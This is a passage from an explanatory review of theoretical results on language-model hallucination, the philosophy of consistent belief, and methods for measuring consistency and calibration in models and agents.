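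The result depends heavily on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not where rules connect facts. A model that has learned to add can correctly sum two numbers nobody has added before. A model can also write a new proof and verify it in Lean. The assumption matters even more in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), which applies Kalai and Vempala's bound to scientific discovery. A discovery is by definition true and absent from the training data, so if the assumption held for all of science, a model could make one only by extraordinary luck.

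Das and Srivastava accept that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce hallucination without stopping a model from innovating. In their experiment with simple models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate. However, the human and AI judges decided only whether each generated text could be a review, which tests for nonsense more than for false claims.

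In another line of theory, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan in 2024 considered a program that sees only valid sentences from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. They proved that the program can eventually do this without error, even though it may never identify the language. Later researchers found that, for many classes of language, a program that tries to cover the full range of valid sentences must either produce some invalid sentences or miss some valid ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) extends this work by proving that programs can handle more collections of languages if they are allowed to hallucinate at a higher rate. These theorems describe programs that run forever, so they do not predict how often a chatbot will be wrong, but they do suggest that a program that avoids error will leave out some valid output.

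### The argument from computability

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) claims that any language model that runs on a computer must hallucinate, whatever its design or training data. It uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

The argument starts with a numbered list of models and a numbered list of all possible questions. The correct answer to question 1 is defined as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on, so every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that number. Model 5, for example, is then wrong about question 5 and every question after it, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

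The proof is valid, but it defines "truth" as a function built to contradict the models. It gives no reason to think that the questions people ask have answers of this kind. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument to show that no model is large enough to avoid hallucinating, and acknowledges that the proof presumes such a function.

Xu and colleagues also count any departure from the one correct answer as hallucination, so "I don't know" is usually a hallucination even though it asserts nothing false. When they discuss practical implications, however, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that a model may decline any number of questions before it answers one. They say that once it answers a question outside its training data, it will be hallucinating in some formal world. But the same is true of a calculator that correctly adds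 3 and 8 for the first time, because its answer is wrong in a formal world where the sum is not 11.

Abstaining on everything would make a model useless, but a model can abstain selectively. One of Xu and colleagues' hard problems is to list every string of a given length made from two letters. There are more than $10^{30}$ such strings of length 100, so no computer could finish the list. A model can avoid a false answer by saying the list is too long. In general, it can answer the questions whose answers it can check and decline the rest. Xu and colleagues add that their main theorem does not apply to models that get information from search engines, databases or other tools.

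The argument matters little in practice, even for models that always answer. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that infinitely many questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users will encounter one only about once in a million questions.

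Suzuki and colleagues prove that, with enough correct training data, a program can make its probability of hallucinating as small as anyone likes. Their program memorises answers and returns a blank for any question it has not seen. If it said "I don't know" instead, and that counted as acceptable, it would never hallucinate. This method is not practical either, because the amount of data required grows exponentially with the length of the text. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than $10^{28}$ possible texts of 20 characters. But the proof does establish that when a chatbot hallucinates often, the cause is its data or its training and not the limit proved by the diagonal argument.

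### Whether general intelligence makes hallucination unavoidable

None of these theorems has a premise about general intelligence. The singleton bound applies equally to a narrow program that only completes obituaries and to a far more intelligent system with the same goal. Kalai and Vempala expect that even an ideal "super-intelligent" model would hallucinate if it aimed only to predict text. A person who had to guess a stranger's birthday would be wrong 364 times out of 365. These errors all come from missing information combined with pressure to answer anyway, and supplying the information or allowing abstention would remove them.

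Breadth makes errors harder to avoid. A general system cannot rely on a list of checked answers, because people will ask questions that aren't on it. For many of these questions it will have some evidence but no proof, as a doctor does with an unusual set of symptoms. If the system has well-calibrated confidence and answers whenever that confidence is at least 90 per cent, up to one in ten of its answers may be wrong. A higher threshold would reduce errors, but the system would answer fewer questions. This trade-off comes from uncertainty, which also affects narrow systems, and the system can still tell users how confident it is. The Consistent Reasoning Paradox is a separate theoretical argument that humanlike intelligence brings error with it, based on a demand for consistency rather than a shortage of data.

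## Whether consistent reasoning is necessary, and whether it forces error

The Consistent Reasoning Paradox is a theorem about systems that try to answer a question correctly however it is worded. It implies that such a system must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer. The theorem applies to general intelligence only if general intelligence requires that kind of consistency. Philosophers have long disagreed about how consistent a mind must be, and much of their debate is about how consistent someone must be to have beliefs at all.

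### Consistency as a condition of having beliefs

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we learn what other people think only from their words and actions, and that we can make sense of these only by assuming that their beliefs are mostly consistent. If a colleague told us in one sentence that a meeting starts at nine and that it starts at noon, then attended at neither time, we would suspect a joke or a misunderstanding before concluding that she believed both. In a passage that Henry Jackman quotes, Davidson wrote that nothing anyone did could be "good enough grounds for the attribution of a straightforwardly and obviously contradictory belief".

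This rests on the idea that a belief gets its content partly from its connections with other beliefs and with action. Someone who believes that it is raining will usually expect wet streets and take an umbrella. If none of these connections held, nothing would make her belief a belief about rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that standards of consistency constrain how we describe minds but do not apply to physical events as such.

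Davidson accepted that people deceive themselves and act against their own better judgement. His essay *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (2004) distinguishes believing a contradiction from believing each of two propositions that contradict each other. To allow for the second, he pictured the mind as several partly independent groups of beliefs and desires. A man can be sure at work that his finances are sound and sure at night that they are not, as long as he keeps the two beliefs apart.

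Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, agreed that believers need some consistency but thought Davidson demanded too much. Davidson wrote of "a large degree of rationality and consistency", yet he doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Cherniak replied that people often speak and act in ways best explained by inconsistent preferences.

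### What a finite mind can manage

Cherniak considered requiring no consistency, perfect consistency or something in between. Without any consistency, beliefs would be useless for predicting behaviour. In his example, Sherlock Holmes has Watson throw a smoke bomb and shout "fire" so that an opponent will reveal where a photograph is hidden by rushing to rescue it. The trick works because the opponent's beliefs about smoke, fire and photographs are consistent. If the opponent were just as likely to believe that fire is good for photographs, Holmes could not predict the reaction.

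To be perfectly consistent, someone would have to find and remove every inconsistency that arose in their beliefs. Suppose those beliefs concern 100 yes-or-no facts. The facts can combine in $2^{100}$ ways, or about $10^{30}$, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one combination makes them all true. Checking a billion combinations a second would take about 40 trillion years. Better methods can skip many of them, but Cherniak argued that even a creature with the resources of the galaxy, and all the time until the universe ran down, would face limits of this kind.

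He also pointed out that we don't hold people to the perfect standard. In 1981 mathematicians accepted the axioms of arithmetic without knowing whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, followed from them, and nobody concluded that they didn't really believe the axioms. Even trying to be perfectly consistent would be irrational, because people have better uses for their time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports that some epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge) reject complete consistency as a standard because people can't check all their beliefs.

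The remaining option is a minimal requirement that a believer remove some inconsistencies but not all. Cherniak holds that how much we can expect of someone depends on how hard the reasoning is and on whether she has the relevant beliefs in mind at the same time. Suppose a trumpet player believes that playing will anger her landlord, and also that she is playing. Something is badly wrong if she is thinking of both beliefs and still cannot conclude that the landlord will be angry, but it is an ordinary lapse if she has not yet put the two together.

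By this standard, a chatbot that contradicts itself within a paragraph has a more serious fault than one that gives different dates for the same birthday in separate conversations, where it has no access to its earlier answers. Saying both that Madrid is south of Paris and that Paris is south of Madrid is also worse than making two statements that only a long proof could show to conflict. Cherniak gave no figure for how much consistency is enough. He was asking what it takes to have beliefs, and general intelligence may well require more consistency than that. But a definition that required more consistency than people can manage would exclude people.

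### The preface paradox

Even someone with unlimited time to think can have good reason to make statements that cannot all be true. Suppose a well-calibrated historian writes a book containing 100 independent claims and is 95 per cent sure of each. The probability that all 100 are true is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 per cent. She should expect about five errors, so she writes in the preface that the book contains at least one. She can be 99.4 per cent sure of that, which is surer than she is of any single claim in the book. Yet her 101 statements cannot all be true. Philosophers call this the preface paradox.

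She could restore consistency by leaving out the admission, but it is the statement she has most reason to believe. She could also cut the weaker claims, but to have a 95 per cent chance that all 100 were true, she would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of each, and very few historical claims meet that standard. Setting a higher bar for assertion only raises the number of claims needed to produce the inconsistency. For someone who asserts whatever she is at least 95 per cent sure of, 59 independent claims can be enough, and a 99 per cent bar raises that number to 459.

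A fallible thinker who makes many claims therefore cannot both assert everything that is likely enough and keep all her assertions consistent. This paradox arises only because flat assertions leave out how confident she is, so treating beliefs as degrees of confidence removes it. On this view, her beliefs are consistent if her degrees of confidence obey the rules of probability. The historian gives each claim 95 per cent and the whole set 0.6 per cent, which obeys those rules.

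This does not excuse every contradiction. If two statements cannot both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 100 per cent, so nobody whose confidences fit together can be more than 50 per cent sure of both. More generally, $n$ statements that cannot all be true can each have a probability of at least $t$ only if

$$n \geq \frac{1}{1-t}$$

At 95 per cent, that takes at least 20 statements. This cannot explain the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai, because any two of them conflict and the model had instructions to answer only if it knew. A conflict among a few answers is therefore much better evidence of a fault than one that appears only across hundreds of statements.

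### The Consistent Reasoning Paradox

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, use a far more demanding definition of consistency: a system reasons consistently if it solves every equivalent wording of any problem it solves. In their simplest example, they ask who is taller, Lisa at 179 cm or John at 178 cm, and then ask again with the names and sentences rearranged; people answer "Lisa" both times.

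The theorem concerns problems such as planning a course of chemotherapy. Jen needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, each of which delivers the drug at a fixed rate, and wants to spend as little time as possible on them. If one treatment is faster, she should use only that one. For example, if the rates are 1/10 and 1/2 per second, she should use the second treatment for two seconds. If the rates are exactly equal, every way of dividing the time is equally good, so the problem has many correct answers.

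This is hard because of how a question can state the rates. Following a 1936 paper by Alan Turing, Bastounis and colleagues let a computer program stand for a number. When asked for the $n$th approximation, the program returns a fraction within $2^{-n}$ of the number. Many different programs describe the same number, and two questions count as equivalent if they differ only in which programs they use for the same numbers.

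A simplified case shows how the theorem's five parts work. The first rate is exactly one half. The second is either also one half, which makes a tie, or differs from it by a tiny amount.

**Part I** says that a narrow system can always be right if each problem has one fixed wording. The system can store the single wording that describes the tie, together with an answer. For any other question, it requests closer and closer approximations until they show which rate is larger. Given a different wording of the tie, it would keep calculating forever but never give a wrong answer.

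**Part II** requires the system to answer every equivalent wording. Any such system will be wrong infinitely often, however large or fast its computer is. To see why, suppose an adversary writes a program that computes the second treatment's rate and contains a copy of the system. The program gives one half as its approximation while it simulates the system working on this same question. When the simulated system answers, the program settles on a number slightly above or below one half, whichever makes the answer wrong. If the answer was to use only the first treatment, for instance, the second turns out to be slightly faster. The earlier approximations are still valid because one half was close enough. Reading the program's code doesn't help the system, since the program's final number depends on the system's answer.

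Unlike in the diagonal argument of Xu and colleagues, every question here has an ordinary correct answer, and the narrow system of Part I can solve every problem in the collection if it gets the right wording.

Part III says that detecting the errors is harder than solving the problems. Suppose the system recommends the first treatment and a perfectly reliable source recommends the second. Both answers are right if the rates are equal, but the system is wrong if the second treatment is slightly faster. A checker who has the source's correct answer still can't tell whether the system is wrong without knowing whether the rates are exactly equal.

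Random guessing doesn't get around this either. Suppose a checker flips coins and reaches the right verdict on every question with probability above one half. Another program could work through the possible coin flips until more than half of them, by probability, had led to the same verdict, which would have to be right. That program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AGI "cannot be 'almost sure'" of its answers. That is misleading, because the theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible question, including ones built to defeat the system. A checker could still be right on 99 per cent of the questions people actually ask, and a model could still be well calibrated on them.

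**Part IV** concerns explanation. A system can correctly answer every question in a family that has one wording per problem. But for one of those questions, no system can prove the answer from the standard axioms of mathematics. That question describes the problem that has more than one correct answer.

**Part V** allows the system to say "I don't know", which lets it be both consistent and trustworthy, meaning never wrong. Given a question and a time limit, the system either gives a correct answer with a proof within that limit or gives up. Suppose the second rate exceeds one half by $2^{-20}$, about a millionth. The system must say "I don't know" if it has time for only ten approximations, but with time for 22 it can be certain that the second treatment is faster. It never answers when the treatments tie, but it will answer every other question if the limit is long enough.

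Bastounis and colleagues define an "I don't know" function that assigns 1 to the questions a system will eventually answer and 0 to those on which it always gives up. In the chemotherapy example, no program can compute this function, since that would mean recognising every tie. A program can only approximate it from one side. Once the system has found an answer, more time will not undo it, but "I don't know" may just mean that the time limit was too short. The system needs a limit because it cannot always tell whether more time would produce an answer. Bastounis and colleagues suggest adding such programs to a chatbot one type of problem at a time, so that the chatbot calls the right program when a prompt identifies the type.

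The Part V system answers only when it has a proof. It estimates no probabilities, so it works quite differently from a system that abstains below a chosen level of confidence. Requiring proof would rule out answers to nearly everything people ask a chatbot about history or medicine.

### The step from the theorem to AGI

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paradox applies to any AGI because an AGI must pass the Turing test, and passing the test requires consistent reasoning. In the test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a computer and a person and tries to work out which is which.

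The first of these claims is doubtful. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by breadth and depth, not by resemblance to a person. A machine that gave itself away by multiplying ten-digit numbers instantly would be no less intelligent for it. Davidson (2004), in *Problems of Rationality*, objects to the test for a different reason. He argues that a computer's answers may show that it has mastered grammar, but the interrogator cannot tell whether it means anything by its words without observing how they relate to the world the two share. This is a reason to deny that passing is enough for thought. It does not refute Bastounis and colleagues, who need the converse, that general intelligence is enough for passing.

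The second claim has a more serious problem, because people are not consistent over the wordings that the theorem relies on. For example, a program might return one half unless it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, in which case it settles on a slightly larger number. Someone who doesn't know whether the conjecture is true cannot tell whether this program is another way of writing "one half". Bastounis and colleagues rightly observe that a person can sometimes answer a question without identifying the number. If the number of polar bears in the Sahara is zero times this number, the answer is zero either way. But Jen's best treatment depends on which rate is larger, and a person who had to choose would be guessing.

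A machine that imitated people would have to guess too, or admit that it did not know. Passing the Turing test therefore requires only as much consistency as people have, and the experiments on framing suggest that people can be inconsistent even when the wording is plain English. Bastounis and colleagues add that the interrogator could tell both players to "always reason consistently". But the person could only try, so a machine that did about as well would still pass.

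The length of the questions is another obstacle. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write a question that a given system will get wrong, but the question is about as long as the system's own program plus at most 3,300 characters of MATLAB code. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 trillion bytes. Reading that many characters at 1,500 a minute would take a person about 2,500 years without a break. Bastounis and colleagues respond that the question needs to include only the code that handles basic arithmetic, which would typically be a tiny part of an AGI. That may be true of a conventional program, but it is far from clear how anyone would isolate the arithmetic in a language model, whose weights serve many purposes at once.

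They also deny that an AGI could refuse very long questions. A person with a scrollbar can find the last digit of 00…01 however many zeros come before it, so they infer that a machine with human-level intelligence must accept questions of any length. But the person can skip almost the whole question, so the example does not show that people can solve problems of any length when they have to read every character. Cherniak noted in 1981 that actual humans, unlike Turing machines, do not have potentially infinite memory and computing time.

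Bastounis and colleagues also report that ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude solved one version of the chemotherapy problem and failed another. These failures do little to support the step from the theorem to AGI, because the theorem does not predict which short questions a particular chatbot will get wrong. Infinitely many errors can also be too improbable for users ever to notice, as Suzuki and colleagues' argument about rare questions shows. The theorem is correct about systems that must answer every equivalent wording, but neither Davidson's argument nor Cherniak's minimum requires a mind to do that.

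### What abstention gains and costs

Few published works respond to the paradox. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, treats it as one of three findings that suggest models should abstain based on calibrated confidence. Another is Yin and colleagues' finding that training models to reason made them more likely to call unavailable software tools, even when they were trained on mathematics problems that involved no tools.

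Ravikumar does not claim that current models have the consistency the theorem assumes, or that a confidence cutoff computes the "I don't know" function. These limits are sensible, but they mean that the evidence that today's models should abstain more often comes from the experiments rather than the theorem. Ravikumar nevertheless holds that benchmarks must stop giving zero credit for abstention if developers are to close the gap that the theorem identifies. The theorem does not support this, since it concerns which programs can exist, not how companies choose between them. Ravikumar does say that the claim would be weakened if post-training alone, without any change in scoring, got a model's error rate below 10 per cent on a suitable test of abstention.

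Abstaining to avoid error may limit what a system can do. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider a system that may abstain but is never wrong, and whose users trust it never to be wrong. They prove that it cannot match human reasoning on every task. In a simple version of the proof, a program queries the system about whether the program itself will stop. If the system answers yes, the program runs forever. If the system answers no or abstains, the program stops at once. A system that is never wrong cannot answer yes, so the program stops. Users who trust the system can work this out, but the system cannot give that answer without making it false.

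The result depends on a strict definition of "human-level", under which a system must be able to solve every individual problem for which some human has a proof. People would fail a similar test, and nobody would conclude that they reason below the human level. Suppose a program runs for ever if a mathematician called Smith says it will stop, and stops otherwise. If Smith is never wrong and her colleagues know it, they can prove that the program stops, but she cannot truthfully say so.

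## How the consistency of language models is tested

The Consistent Reasoning Paradox concerns every equivalent wording of a question, which is too many to test, so researchers test a sample. They collect two or more answers that ought to agree and measure how much they differ. This method often needs no answer key, so it works even for questions that nobody can answer yet.

### Repeating the same prompt

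The simplest test gives a model the same prompt several times. With agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser, researchers usually compare whether each attempt succeeded. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding five times out of five is

$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

while its chance of succeeding at least once is $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97 per cent. Researchers call the first measure pass^5 and the second pass@5. But an agent could also average 80 per cent by always solving the same four-fifths of the tasks and never solving the rest, and then both measures would be 80 per cent. An average of 80 per cent is therefore compatible with anything from 33 to 80 per cent on pass^5.

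The data company Toloka tested 18 models on routine office tasks in *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. GPT-5.5 came first with a pass^5 of 52 per cent, meaning that it succeeded on 52 per cent of the tasks in all five attempts. It reached only about 60 per cent on the most generous scoring, so it must have solved largely the same tasks each time and failed largely the same ones. With a 60 per cent chance on every task, it would have succeeded five times running on just 8 per cent of them. Toloka's description of the 52 per cent result as roughly a coin flip is therefore misleading.

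Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this more directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the outcome consistency for that task is

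$$(2\hat{p} - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed and one fails, and 0.04 if the attempts split three to two. The final score is the average over all tasks.

Princeton's *Agent* and *Benchmark* pages list an accuracy of 62.8 per cent and an outcome consistency of 0.60 for GPT-5.5 on GAIA, which means that two runs of the same task ended the same way about 75 per cent of the time. If GPT-5.5 had been equally likely to succeed on every task, the figure would have been 53 per cent. It did better on the airline tasks. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 79.5 per cent and a consistency of 0.83, or about 89 per cent agreement between runs.

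An agent can have a high consistency score and still be inaccurate. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9 per cent of the tasks but had a consistency of 0.84, equal to the highest in the table, because it nearly always failed. Outcome consistency also does not distinguish between different wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai and would get a perfect score, since all three were wrong.

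Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months but that overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved only a little. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of approaching a task and so vary more from run to run. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. The changing order matters to an auditor who has to follow what the agent did, but it may be harmless if every order works.

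In *New Paper*, an essay on the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider the objection that consistency will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. They accept this in principle, but say that unsupervised, high-stakes work would require accuracy of 99.9 to 99.999 per cent. An agent that is 99.9 per cent accurate would succeed five times in a row 99.5 per cent of the time.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures the randomness of its sampling as well as its ignorance. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, two draws match 51 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 77 per cent at 0.5, and always at zero, apart from rounding effects. The model knows the same amount in all three cases, so a low temperature can make a guess look like settled knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and they warn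 that agents may be less consistent at the higher settings that sometimes maximise accuracy. Variation can also be harmless when a question has several right answers, as when a model asked for a French city names Lyon once and Lille the next time.

### Changing the wording, the order or the format

A paraphrase test rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task, then divided an agent's accuracy on the new versions by its accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1. GPT-5.5 scored 1.00 on the airline tasks and 0.91 on GAIA. An airline agent has only a few actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same action. On GAIA, a misreading can lead the agent to run an entirely different web search.

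The ratio compares totals, so it can hide a lot of inconsistency. If rewording makes an agent fail ten tasks that it used to solve and solve ten that it used to fail, the ratio is still 1. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal the changes, but some of them would have happened without rewording. A good paraphrase test therefore also repeats the original prompt to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

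The results of a consistency test also depend on which paraphrases it uses. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that most tests select paraphrases that keep the same meaning and vary the language, without searching for the wordings most likely to produce a wrong answer. Such tests estimate how well a model copes with ordinary rewording but provide little information about its worst-case performance.

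Many multiple-choice tests count the option whose text the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a correct option can lose because it is awkwardly phrased. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) instead scored each option by its most probable paraphrase. This change brought English and Spanish scores closer together in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one. Some of the apparent difference in knowledge between the two languages had come from phrasing.

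Other tests keep the instructions the same and change details that should not matter. In the airline simulation, Rabanser and colleagues changed a departure time from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM" and renamed the field "flight_number" as "flightNumber". GPT-5.5 kept 92 per cent of its accuracy, a loss of fewer than two of the 26 tasks. Apparent progress between models also rests on only a few tasks. When the airline tasks were paraphrased, GPT-5.2 kept 87 per cent of its accuracy, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and GPT-5.5 kept all of it, a difference of about two tasks.

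### Negation and implication

Logical tests use questions whose answers constrain each other. If a model accepts a statement, it should reject the statement's negation. If it accepts that an animal is a sparrow, it should also accept that the animal is a bird, and give the second claim at least as high a probability as the first.

Language models still have trouble with negation. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) used 350 hand-checked families of logically related questions. GPT-5.4, answering without worked examples, was consistent on 86 per cent of the propositional logic questions and 84 per cent of those about conditional fallacies, but only 50 per cent of those with nested negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Explicit reasoning helped mainly with the negations and the fallacies, but it introduced a new failure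 on questions about quantities such as "all" and "some". People also find nested negations hard, though the effect was much larger in the models. The questions came from templates, so the 50 per cent figure may not apply to the sentences people normally write.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that models' accuracy depended greatly on whether the same negation was written as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the separate word "not".

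Larger models do not always do better on these tests. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared the probabilities that models gave to logically related statements. In all three model families it tested, including Google's Gemma 3, larger models were often less consistent on implication and on chains of two implications. According to the paper, this does not necessarily mean that the larger models reason worse overall, because spreading probability differently can break one rule while improving performance elsewhere.

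Medical reviewing is a more realistic test. To judge whether a clinical trial is biased, reviewers answer detailed questions, and a fixed rule turns their answers into a verdict. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) asked ten models for both the detailed answers and a direct verdict. The best models very rarely broke the rules about which questions to answer, but their direct verdicts often differed from the ones their answers implied. Across the five areas of bias, GPT-5.1's direct verdict was right and the implied one wrong in 974 cases, and the reverse was true in 245. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 721 and 319.

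These results count against treating consistency as a substitute for accuracy. Making the verdicts follow from the detailed answers would have removed every contradiction but made both models less accurate. An inconsistency shows that at least one of the conflicting answers is wrong, but not which one to change.

### Probabilities that a bettor can exploit

A model's probabilities should also be consistent with each other, and a natural measure of their inconsistency is how much money the model would be certain to lose by betting on them. Suppose a model gives an event a 60 per cent chance and its opposite a 55 per cent chance, and bets at those odds. It will pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if the event happens, and 55p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects £1.15, pays out £1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 15p. If the two probabilities had added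 up to less than 100 per cent, the bettor would have bought both tickets from the model instead. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built a test on this idea. They imagined a bettor trading against a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities and moves its prices as the bettor trades. This makes the guaranteed profit smaller than 15p. If $a$ is the probability of the event and $b$ the probability of its opposite, the profit is

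$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\right)$$

in units of the market maker's stake. For 60 and 55 per cent, $V$ is about 0.023, or 2.3p on a stake of £1. The bettor earns it by moving the prices to 52.6 and 47.4 per cent, which add up to 100. Paleka and colleagues counted anything from 0.01 upwards as a failure, which is about what 50 and 60 per cent would produce.

The measure treats errors near certainty as more serious. Probabilities of 89 and 1 per cent add up to 90, and probabilities of 50 and 60 per cent add up to 110. Both pairs miss 100 by ten points, but the bettor gains more than five times as much from the first. This is sensible, since someone who says 1 per cent when the answer should be 11 is wrong by a factor of eleven.

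The researchers applied ten such checks to forecasts about events in 2024 that happened after the models' training data ended. The questions came from prediction markets and news articles. The researchers compared consistency with accuracy, measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The table shows four of the checks. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

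| Check | What must hold | Failures by o1-mini (market questions) | Correlation with accuracy (market) | Correlation with accuracy (news) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | The same question gets the same probability | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, B is at least as probable | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
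| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of its time, failed more than half of the negation checks on market questions. Newer models may well do better.

The conditional check predicted accuracy best, probably in part because it is hard to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster that answers 50 per cent to everything passes the other three checks in the table but fails this one, because 50 per cent of 50 per cent is 25 per cent. The combined measure also predicted accuracy a little better than the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, whose correlations with accuracy were 0.55 and 0.38. But the study covered few forecasters, and some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more accurate and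 more consistent. On the news questions, forecasters that did better on negation were, if anything, slightly less accurate.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether making GPT-4o mini more consistent would also make its forecasts more accurate. Their program asked the model several related questions, calculated the prices to which the bettor would move its forecasts, and returned those prices as the new forecasts. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks the program used, but they were not reliably more accurate, or more consistent on the other checks. Training a model to pass these checks could likewise make it more consistent without adding to its knowledge.

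### Systematic and random errors

Repeated answers can also show what kind of mistakes a model makes. Suppose that the right answer to a question is 100. One model answers 110 every time. Another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first model's error is all bias, a consistent lean in the wrong direction, and the second's is all variance, or scatter around its own average. In general,

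$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when none of the error comes from variance and 1 when all of it does. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, generally with at least 30 answers per question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities and varied the worked examples in the prompts, so the variance in these tests includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as random sampling.

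Errors became more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions also tended to be harder, which could have explained the result. So the researchers compared answers to the same question that had longer or shorter reasoning than usual. Those with longer reasoning were clearly more incoherent, although about equally accurate.

In the Qwen3 family, which ran up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence on easy questions fell as models got larger. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, but bias shrank much faster than variance as size increased.

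Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has an error of 100, with 60 from bias and 40 from variance, and a larger model has an error of 25, with 5 from bias and 20 from variance. The larger model has less bias and half the variance, but variance makes up 80 per cent of its error, compared with 40 per cent for the small model.

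Hägele and colleagues predict that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their experiments offer some support for this, but nearly all used tasks with a clear correct target. The researchers accept that if developers train a capable model towards a badly specified goal, bias could account for most of its errors.

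Bias and variance need different remedies. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias did not change. Averaging would correct the model that alternates between 90 and 110, but not the one that always answers 110. Averaging also helps little when an agent acts in the world, because the agent usually cannot undo a payment to try the task again.

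## How calibration is measured

A consistency test compares a model's answers with each other, but a calibration test requires knowing which answers are right. It also requires many answers, because one answer cannot show whether 70 per cent confidence was too high.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90 per cent confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 right, and it gives 50 per cent on the other 40 and gets 20 right, for a total of 62. Another model also gets 62 right, but it gives 62 per cent confidence every time. The common measures disagree about which model has the better confidence.

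### Calibration error

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the answers by confidence into groups called bins. In each bin they take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|a_k - c_k|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_k$ the number in bin $k$, $a_k$ the share of those that are right and $c_k$ their average confidence. For the 90/50 model this is

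$$0.6 \times |0.7 - 0.9| + 0.4 \times |0.5 - 0.5| = 0.12$$

The always-62 model has an error of 0, so it is perfectly calibrated, like the forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning. But because it gives every answer the same confidence, it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

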